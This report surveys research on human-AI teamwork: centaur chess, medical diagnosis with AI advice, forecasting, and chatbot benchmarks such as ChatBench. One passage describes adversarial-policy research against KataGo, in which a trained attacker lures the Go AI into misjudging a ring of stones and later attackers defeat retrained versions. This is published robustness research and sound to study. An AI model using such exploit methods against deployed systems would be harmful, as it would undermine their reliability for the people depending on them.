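| Manager | Team score |
| --- | --- |
| A strong version of Stockfish, looking one half-move ahead | 48% |
| The same engine at its best search depth | 50% |
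| A network trained on which partner does better in which positions | 54% |
| An "oracle" that can simulate both partners and the opponent | 80% |

Being much stronger at chess helped the Stockfish manager very little. Searching 15 half-moves ahead, it would have scored 94% if it had been allowed to choose its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it suffered from a "curse of knowledge". It rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela would play the moves that followed.

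The trained network saw only the board, not the moves its partners proposed. Its attention patterns suggest that it learned something about which pieces were under attack, but there was no sign that it predicted its partners' moves. It seems to have learned which kinds of position suited each partner. This fits ZackS's emphasis on knowing their engines, and it is clearer evidence of synergy than the Stockfish manager's score, because that team falls far below its best member if Stockfish counts as a third member.

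What the network had learned was hard to describe. A deep network given 15 familiar features, such as material, mobility and the freedom of the king, recovered some of the gain and scored 47%. A simple weighted sum of the same features chose the same partner every time. The old rule that people are better at long-term positional judgment and machines at tactics apparently no longer describes the difference well enough to be useful.

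Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela. The trained manager and the Stockfish manager both beat Leela alone at the first step up, but neither did at the next two. Even at those steps, the oracle made large gains while rarely choosing Maia's moves, so a few of Maia's moves were still valuable, but the managers couldn't find them.

Real teams shouldn't be expected to match the oracle's score, because the oracle knew how the opponent would reply. Maia is also an imperfect substitute for a person, and the managers could only choose between finished moves, while a human player can ask the engine to look at a new idea. But the experiment shows how the advantage could disappear in practice while the weaker partner still has good moves to offer.

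### When the advantage ended

Commentators put the end of the team's advantage anywhere from about 2010 to 2017, and some correspondence players think it hasn't ended. The PAL/CSS series stopped in 2008, so it has no results from the engines of the 2010s. Krakowski and colleagues' data run to 2017 but include no games between teams and engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026, found that human-AI collaboration was among the less explored topics.

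Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) argues that the human role is over. It says that the person's main job was to decide which engine to trust when engines disagreed, and that engines have for years been too strong for this to help. It adds that software now does that job. Researchers combined up to ten versions of the program AlphaZero, trained for different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

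Correspondence chess is the best case for the view that humans still add something to engines. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation's 2023 rules let them consult engines as long as they decide their own moves. Jon Edwards, who won the world title in the early 2020s, has described planning as his main contribution. In one game he spent 38 moves manoeuvring to force a single pawn advance, far beyond what an engine could search, but the game ended in a draw. He reportedly won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered a wrong move and the other because an opponent withdrew. If so, his title is stronger evidence that he avoided accidents than that he found better moves than the engine.

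Frequent draws make the question hard to settle. Krakowski and colleagues found that 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games were drawn. The more games are drawn, the smaller the advantage of even a player who never loses. The table gives that player's score and the equivalent lead in Elo points.

| Share of games drawn | Highest possible score | Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
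| 39% | 80.5% | 246 |
| 54% | 73% | 173 |
| 77% | 61.5% | 81 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |

At a draw rate of 95%, a match of 1,000 games would have about 50 decisive results. If the team won 30 of them and the engine 20, the difference could easily be luck. So a long run of draws doesn't prove that people add nothing, but it does mean that whatever they add rarely changes the result, which is what matters to a player choosing between a team and an engine.

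The survival of correspondence chess isn't evidence that humans improve on engines either. Players can match an engine, and so compete respectably, just by copying its moves, as long as they enter them correctly and in time. Some may also enjoy the analysis for its own sake.

A direct test would be easy to design. Correspondence players would play against unattended engines with the same hardware and the same number of days, and both sides would have opening books prepared in advance. In a second set of games, the engine would also get extra computing worth as much as the person's time.

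### Buying the person's share

The Flyingfatman game suggests what the second comparison might show. Mission Control needed to see another two or three moves ahead, or four to six half-moves. If each half-move doubled the work, that would have taken 16 to 64 times as much computing at that point in the game. The engine could have done some of this without extra hardware, since it was playing quickly and had time left. The rest would have required much more hardware in 2007, and a person who knew where to look could substitute for it.

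That kind of contribution gets easier to replace every year. Faster computers and better search let engines look further ahead, and an engine can be programmed to spend longer on dangerous positions. Opening preparation largely means choosing lines for an engine to analyse, which software can also do at scale. A team today has to find something that its opponent won't also find with extra computing. Judging by the draws, chess players have mostly run out of such things, but Go turned out to have at least one.

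### The Go exploit

Go programs passed the best human players in the 2010s, and by 2022 the leading free program, KataGo, was far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a smaller enemy group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

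In 2023 one of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, while each searched 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then playing on a popular Go server, and beat that bot in a game where he gave it a huge handicap of nine extra stones at the start.

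In this unusual form of teamwork, one program found the weakness before the game and a person exploited it without needing to be better at Go in general.

KataGo's rating did not reveal its weakness. Ratings put players in a single order, but the attacking program beat KataGo, KataGo beat people, and people could easily beat the attacking program, as Shoresh and Loewenstein point out. No list of ratings can represent such a circle. Ordinary opponents also had no reason to build the rings, so even a very long series of normal games would not have exposed the weakness.

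More computing also did little to stop the attacks, so KataGo's developer tried adding positions from them to the program's training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested two of the resulting versions. A retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added more attack positions, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

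The defence helped somewhat, since the original attack had won more often against KataGo without it. But the defence taught KataGo about particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness, and each new attacker found a variation that still worked. The researchers note that a person would find the new shapes easy to handle. Someone sitting beside KataGo could therefore have saved games it was about to lose, if they knew when to step in. This is still a prediction, because these later tests matched programs only against other programs.

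## Diagnosis, forecasting and other single judgments

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person looks at one case, such as a scan or a photograph, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. This is simpler than playing chess or Go, where teams make a long series of linked decisions against an opponent. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed mainly experiments with single judgments. They looked for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 that gave scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These report 106 experiments, which yield 370 comparisons because many included several versions of the AI or several measures of performance.

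### One scale for 370 comparisons

Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the two groups. J corrects a small upward bias and is about 0.98 when each group has 20 people. Suppose that teams average 75% and people alone average 70%. Then g is about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10 points and about 0.25 if it is 20 points. Converting g back into percentage points therefore requires knowing the standard deviation.

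Augmentation averaged 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one. Synergy averaged −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. In these experiments, AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone.

The average synergy stays negative, between −0.28 and −0.19, whichever single comparison, experiment or paper is left out, and standard tests showed no sign of publication bias. They did show signs of it for augmentation, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for it, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 is probably too high. The method is also slightly biased against teams, because the baseline is whichever score is higher, the person's or the AI's. When the two are about equally good, chance determines which scores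 higher in the experiment, so the baseline tends to be too high.

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in synergy across results to something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular team.

### Who was better to begin with

| Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
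| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When people were better than the AI, teams usually beat both. When the AI was better, teams beat people alone by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI, so they closed a little over half of the gap between people and the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and they may simply have favoured their own answers. This habit alone could produce synergy when the person is better than the AI and a loss when the AI is better. For example, people might keep their answer 90% of the time when only they are right, and accept the AI's answer 50% of the time when only it is right. If only the person is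 right in 20% of cases and only the AI in 10%, the team beats the person by 3 percentage points. If the 20% and the 10% are swapped, the same habits leave the team 1 point below the AI.

Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85% of the comparisons. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, which asked for open-ended work such as a text or an image. The average for creation tasks isn't clearly above zero, though it is significantly higher than the average for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think it is higher because creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over, while in most decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task. However, they analysed each factor in a separate regression, so creation tasks may have come out better partly because the AI systems of the time were worse at them than people were.

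### Experiments from before current models

The sample ends seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the sample consists mostly of experiments with simple classifiers, so its averages may not describe work with current systems.

If people keep working with AI in the same way, the table suggests that synergy will become rarer and augmentation larger as models improve, because more tasks will move from the first row to the second. But people work differently with a chatbot that answers questions and drafts whole documents than with a classifier that supplies a label. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to be informative. The review also leaves out tasks that either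 the person or the AI can't attempt alone, although a team might be most useful there.

Most of the experiments also couldn't measure how well people catch rare but serious errors. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee warned that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. In the typical study each person judged about 30 cases, so about one participant in 33 would encounter an AI error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

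### Feedback and explanations

People in those short sessions also rarely found out whether the AI had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and recorded whether each experiment let people learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any of their conditions.

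| Conditions | Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are subsets of the first two. The evidence that feedback by itself has an effect is only weak, as the data favour models with a feedback effect over models without one by a factor of 2.4. That factor rises to 21 among conditions with explanations, but feedback made no clear difference without them. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can check whether the AI deserves their trust.

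This is plausible, but no study in the set varied feedback within an experiment, so the comparison is between studies, and researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks or participants. Berger and colleagues added each factor from the original review to their model in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. That is reassuring, but adjusting for one factor at a time can't remove the combined effect of several. The 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations also come from at most ten papers, and their interval includes zero. The best-supported finding in the table is that explanations without feedback were associated with a loss.

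In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals. Learning to follow the AI can raise a team's score to the AI's own score, but not above it.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, calls the earlier verdict "overly pessimistic". The average for the existing experiments hasn't changed, but the reanalysis weakens the case for generalizing from them to workplaces where people use the same system for months and see how its advice turns out. Not all workplaces are like that, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback makes learning hard. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational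 person to find the right answer.

In another meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) reached a compatible result. People did better with an AI that explained its answers than with no AI, but little better than with an AI that gave only answers. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, gave some participants an AI only during training and others an AI only during the test. Those who had trained with the AI found 74.7% of the cancers when tested without it, while those who used it during the test found 70.6%. The interval for the difference is 0.3 to 8 percentage points. So training with an AI can improve people's own judgment, and an experiment that compares people with and without AI only during the test would miss that benefit.

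### Doctors who see the AI's answer

Even experts can use advice poorly. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how professional radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that they found no average improvement and attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

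To see how these errors interact, suppose half of all patients have a disease. A radiologist looks at a patient's scan and estimates a 30% chance of disease (odds of 3/7), while the AI estimates 80% (odds of 4).

- If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds. This gives 12/7, or 63%.
- If the AI has picked up everything the radiologist saw and more, the radiologist's estimate adds nothing, and the answer is 80%.
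- A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies by the square root of 4 instead. This gives 6/7, or 46%.

The radiologist would then call the case negative, although both correct calculations favour the disease. When the radiologist and the AI agree, the errors partly cancel. If the radiologist's own estimate had been 70%, the same mistakes would have produced 82%, which lies between the correct answers of 80% with full overlap and 90% with no overlap. The errors do the most harm when the two disagree, which is when the advice could have changed the diagnosis.

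Hospital records of how often radiologists agree with an AI don't show whether they were right to agree. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84.1% of cases when it reported an embolism and in 97.2% when it reported none. Two competent readers would often agree independently, so high agreement doesn't show that the AI influenced the radiologists. And without a confirmed diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the 16% of alerts that radiologists rejected were false alarms or embolisms they missed.

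The answer a doctor gets from a chatbot depends on what the doctor tells it and asks, whereas a classifier gives the same answer to anyone who shows it the same scan. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it, so the doctors' marginal contribution was negative. They may have overruled good answers, as the radiologists apparently did, and may also have asked questions that didn't draw those answers out. Members of the public also have trouble getting good answers from chatbots for this second reason.

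Later work reports large benefits for some doctors. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors diagnosing the rarest diseases tested, with an incidence below 0.001%, all scored between 46.67% and 50% with an AI, although their scores without it differed widely. This is clear augmentation for the weaker doctors. But their scores would also converge if they all copied the same AI, so the narrow range is not evidence that the doctors added anything to the AI's answers.

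AI can greatly outperform doctors on selected cases. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues in which a system of coordinated models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published case conferences, compared with an average of 20% for 21 physicians. The cases were unusually difficult, the physicians were generalists who couldn't use a search engine or consult colleagues, and the study is a preprint from the system's developer. The results also don't include a team score, so they don't measure how much the system would have helped the physicians.

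Using AI may also change the baseline. In an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), reported by Margondai and colleagues, experienced endoscopists working without AI found adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. The study had only 19 endoscopists, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so a loss of skill is only one possible explanation. If skill did decline, augmentation could grow over time without any improvement in the team, because people alone would be getting worse.

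### Doctors and models that answer separately

Another way to form a team is to have the doctor answer without seeing the AI's answer, then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that this works better than giving doctors the AI's advice. Its data include an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed the growths in 504 colonoscopy videos. At least two weeks later they diagnosed the same videos again, this time with advice from an AI that was right 79% of the time. This lets researchers compare the answers the doctors gave with advice to a statistical combination of their original answers and the AI's.

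The two-week gap between sessions creates a problem for other uses of the data. Campagner and colleagues include an experiment that fits the same description among their seven clinical cases, and they treat the final diagnosis as a revision of the first. But a doctor may give a different answer after two weeks because the AI was persuasive or because the doctor reads the same video differently on different days. In another of their cases, 21 medical professionals from a hospital in Siena classified 20 heart traces with a simulated AI.

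Larger groups can also combine separate answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) found that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the group's diagnoses of written cases. Groups with several people and several models did best. The proposed explanation is that people and models make systematically different errors.

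*Tool and Trainer?* gives an idea of how much shared errors reduce a committee's accuracy. Participants without an AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. A new member who is no more accurate than the others but makes different mistakes can recover some of that five-point gap. Any extra vote may help, so the fair comparison for adding a model to a group of doctors is adding another doctor.

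People and algorithms can make different errors on the same image. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with several algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on chest X-rays. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but radiologists beat every algorithm on a subset containing 29.6% of the cases. The algorithms' predictions defined this subset, so in principle a hospital could know in advance which scans to send to a radiologist. However, the comparison somewhat favours people, because the reference answer for each scan was the majority vote of five other radiologists. A mistake that radiologists tend to share would therefore count as correct.

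### Stock orders and crowdfunding

Two studies with current language models got opposite results outside medicine. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had 69 participants in a classroom play a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock for a shop. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is a draft paper on predicting which crowdfunding projects will raise the most money.

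| Task and score | People | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock orders (normalised profit) | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 |
| Crowdfunding (rank correlation with money raised) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Even without the language model, the people in the stock game saw the recommendation of a standard ordering algorithm, which scored 0.376 by itself. The language model saw that recommendation too. So the game tests what a language model adds for people who already have conventional software, which is the more useful test for a firm that has it. Averaged over three versions of the game, the team scored 0.0496 more than the better of the two baselines, a gain of about 10%.

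Baek and colleagues also asked whether individuals benefit. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the group can outscore both baselines even though no player beats the higher of the AI's score and their own score without it. Against this stricter baseline for each person, the average gains were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 in the three versions, and only the first was statistically significant. The mean of the three is about 0.019, less than half of the headline gain.

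No one played the same version both with and without the language model, so the researchers had to estimate how many people gained by comparing groups. If 80% of people would score below some level on the stricter baseline, but only 20% score below it with the AI, then at least 60% must have moved up past that level. By this reasoning, at least 60%, 30% and 36% of players gained in the three versions. These players didn't necessarily all add skill, since some would beat the AI by luck if they changed its orders at random, and the 30% comes from the version in which the average gain was slightly negative.

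The changes players made are better evidence of skill. In one version, some orders never arrived, but the standard algorithm still counted them as on their way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes missed this, and players responded by ordering more. They also adjusted orders for the season and after sudden jumps in demand. The benefit disappeared when the model placed the orders and people only offered guidance every four rounds, an arrangement that scored 0.464. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) also found that AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams at checking whether social-science results could be reproduced, but they did no better than people working without AI.

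In the crowdfunding study, people and models compared 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person, one of three investors with business degrees. When Csaszar and colleagues merged the rankings, adding the best person to the best model lowered the correlation with the actual results from 0.74 to 0.67. Adding a second strong model raised it to 0.77, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

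A poor choice of weights doesn't seem to explain the loss. If merging worked roughly like averaging two standardised scores, the drop to 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and the model's. At that correlation, even the best weights would have improved on the model by less than 0.01. The investor had some ability to predict success, but the model's ranking already reflected nearly all of it.

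That conclusion applies to one investor and 30 projects, and people do better on another measure. Csaszar and colleagues also calculated how much money each evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. As a group, 346 managers recruited online had a correlation of only 0.19, but their share was 85%, close to several leading models and far above the best investor's 50%. However, this measure depends heavily on the largest project, which raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total. Missing that project is enough to account for the gap between evaluators with shares over 83% and those with less than 50%.

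Nobody discussed the crowdfunding projects with a model before deciding, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from working together. Its results are consistent with the evidence from *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people's forecasting errors overlap too much with those of current models for an easy gain.

### Who knew what

Private information can't explain why some of these mixtures succeeded and another failed. In the stock game, players and the language model had the same sales history, product descriptions and dates. The crowdfunding study also gave both sides the same project summaries, and the doctors and models in Zöller and colleagues' study worked from written cases.

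The overlap between the members' errors and the gap between their scores explain more. In the stock game, people and the AI were almost equally good, and people noticed some events that the model missed. Players also saw each round's demand and deliveries. This feedback was often delayed, because an order could take several rounds to arrive, but most of the older experiments gave none. In the crowdfunding study, the model was far ahead, and its ranking already contained most of the information in the investor's ranking.

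Experiments give people and the AI the same information to make the comparison fair, but at work people often have information the AI lacks. A doctor can examine the patient, a buyer can phone the supplier, and an investor can meet the founders. Results from written summaries may therefore underestimate what people add in those jobs. They may also overestimate how well people will use the AI, because people with their own information have to judge how much of it the AI already has, and the radiologists were bad at this.

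The advantage also lasts only as long as the human alone has the information. Once the doctor has typed the patient's account into the record, the AI can use it too. The doctor can then add only what they noticed but didn't write down, or judged differently from the AI.

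## Testing a model together with its users

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to write up the symptoms as a doctor would, because the model can use only what the person writes. A solo benchmark doesn't test this step, because its author supplies the complete question and a program marks the model's answer. Real users can lose the benefit of a capable model by leaving out an important fact, asking a different question from the one they need answered, or not choosing the right suggestion when the model gives it.

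A little accounting separates these losses. Let p be the share of conversations in which the model gives the right answer, u the share of those in which the user adopts it, and v the share of the other conversations in which the user ends up right anyway. Then

T = p·u + (1 − p)·v

Missing facts and misdirected questions lower p, and trouble choosing among suggestions lowers u. A solo benchmark measures what p would be if every user typed in the whole question, with u set to 1.

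### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured these losses in a randomised trial, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to read as if the symptoms were their own. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

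Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people without a chatbot, who had their ordinary tools, so the uplift from the chatbots was zero or negative.

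Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. In about half of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The chatbots named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or somewhat more, compared with 94.9% when given the full text. Users' final answers were right about half as often as the chatbots named a relevant condition, so u was at most about one half. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

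An older test shows that incomplete descriptions can lead to poor responses even when nobody has to choose among suggestions. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT open-ended prompts with missing information to imitate people diagnosing themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the response correct in only 31% of 94 cases. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a response had to satisfy both groups.

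The 94.9% in the Oxford trial is easy to misread as the score of an alternative to the team. A patient can't choose "AI alone", because somebody has to describe the symptoms. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that studies of human-AI interaction usually presuppose a baseline in which one member works alone, which rules out tasks that neither could do alone. They propose dividing the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

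I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The redundant part is available from either source alone, while the synergistic part is available only from both together. Synergy here means an amount of information, not a difference in scores. Suppose a user knows one binary digit, a chatbot knows another, and the right answer is whether the two digits match. Neither digit alone gives any information about the answer, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergistic.

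Self-diagnosis is partly like this, since the patient describes the symptoms and the model supplies the medical knowledge. The models' solo score measures how well they do when given a doctor's written description. It is a useful target for a better chatbot, perhaps one that asks more questions, but it doesn't measure a service that the participants could have used.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

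The Oxford trial used only ten scenarios, all medical. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether the same gap appears on an ordinary benchmark. They took 396 questions in five subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and collected answers from people alone, models alone and people chatting with a model. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

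The main study recruited 650 online workers in the United States, who earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Each answered three questions unaided and nine with a chatbot. Half, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, and the others could use it immediately. Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one message for each of the nine questions, but nobody told them what to write.

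Chang and colleagues also scored the models in more than one way. The usual method makes a model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work out the answer. Their "free-text" method pastes in the question and the options, lets the model respond freely, and then extracts its choice. They collected 50 answers per question from each model with each method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The team scores come from people who could use the chatbot right away.

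| Model and subject | People alone | Model, letter only | Model, free text | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
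| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, people did much better with GPT-4o than without it, but significantly worse than GPT-4o did alone when it answered in free text. Synergy was −7, −15 and −21 points in the three maths subjects. Using GPT-4o's letter-only scores instead would have given +14, +21 and +8 from the same conversations. So a poor measurement of the AI alone can make a team appear to outperform the AI when it actually does clearly worse.

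In all five subjects tested by Chang and colleagues, the model with the higher free-text score when working alone also had the higher team score. Their conclusion that solo accuracy fails to predict the accuracy of users with the model is therefore too strong when the aim is to choose the better assistant. Solo accuracy was much worse at predicting the size of the gap. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points on average when each worked alone, but its users led Llama's users by only 9 points, or 5 among people who answered first without help.

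Some of this narrowing is expected. The formula above is equivalent to T = v + p·(u − v), so a difference in p between two models is multiplied by u − v. If users adopt 80% of the right answers they see and get 40% of the other questions right anyway, a 25-point difference between models becomes a 10-point difference between teams. The choice of model matters less to people who do better without the model's answer.

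Across individual questions, the correlation between the free-text score and the team's score was about 0.45. If users had been as likely as the model to answer each question correctly, random variation from small samples would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. Combining people's solo accuracy with the model's raised the correlation only to 0.55 for users who answered before consulting the chatbot and 0.63 for those who went straight to it.

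### Where the conversations went wrong

Only 34% of conversations followed the sequence assumed in a benchmark, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. To find where the others diverged, Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o label the transcripts. They looked closely at questions that a model always got right by itself but for which the user submitted a wrong answer.

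| In conversations that ended in a wrong answer | GPT-4o | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave the right answer | 36% | 23% |
| The model gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| The model gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

Most of the loss therefore came from a lower p. Users had usually asked a related but different question, often leaving out a fact needed to solve a maths problem. Users who rejected or overlooked a right answer account for a smaller but still substantial share, 36%.

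Users also got some questions right that the model alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The model had supplied the right answer in 49% of these cases for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama, and the user's wording seems to have helped it. In about 10% of these conversations, the model went from a wrong or unclear answer to a right one. Some of the other correct answers must be luck, since someone who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

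The chatbot's effect on users can be measured more cleanly in people who first answered without help. With the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. At those rates, a person who gets a share H of the answers right without help gains 0.54·(1 − H) and loses 0.10·H, so the chatbot helps on balance if H is below about 84%. The break-even point will vary with the subject and the model, but an expert who scores above it could lose accuracy from advice that helps most people.

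The study may exaggerate the loss from incomplete questions, because the software prevented users from copying and pasting the text. Chang and colleagues did this partly to stop people from using other chatbots and partly because a real question is usually in the user's head. The restriction is reasonably realistic for someone wondering about a symptom, but unrealistic for a student with a worksheet, who could paste in the text or photograph it and get a result closer to the free-text score.

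### Skill with an AI as a separate ability

A team's score depends on which people take part as well as which model they use. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, try to separate the two with item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. In its simplest form, the theory gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between them sets the chance of a right answer. Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. A simplified version of the model is

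log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − β

log-odds of a right answer with the AI = κ − β

where β is the question's difficulty, θ the person's solo ability and κ their ability with the AI. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose two people both have θ = 0, so each gets half of the questions with β = 0 right. If one has κ = 1 and the other κ = 2, they will score 73% and 88% with the same chatbot. Nothing in their solo scores would have told them apart.

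Riedl and Rosas found that the two abilities were distinct in data from 667 people. Their evidence is a difference of 50.9 in expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a statistical model predicts unseen answers. The difference is about five times its standard error of 10.2.

People who were better at working out what others know and adapting to it, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better when working with the AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that as a user's perspective-taking varied from moment to moment, the quality of the AI's replies varied with it. This makes it less likely that fixed differences between people, such as education, explain the whole result. But the pattern could also arise because some questions are easier both to explain and to answer, and the findings don't show that training people in perspective-taking would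 raise their scores.

Riedl and Weidmann report "synergy" of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8b. They compare the teams with people working alone, so this report calls the gain augmentation, and it doesn't show that the teams beat the models. The two models and the number of participants closely match those in ChatBench, so the study appears to be a second analysis of the same conversations rather than independent confirmation.

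If so, their figures are much larger than the raw gains, which average about 20 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Llama in the table above. This may be partly because a fixed improvement in log-odds raises accuracy most near 50%. An increase of 1.3 takes a person from 50% to 79%, but only from 80% to 94%. An estimate for an average person on an average question can therefore exceed the average gain across easy and hard questions. The same effect may contribute to their finding that the weakest users gained most while the strongest still had the highest scores.

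### The case for testing teams routinely

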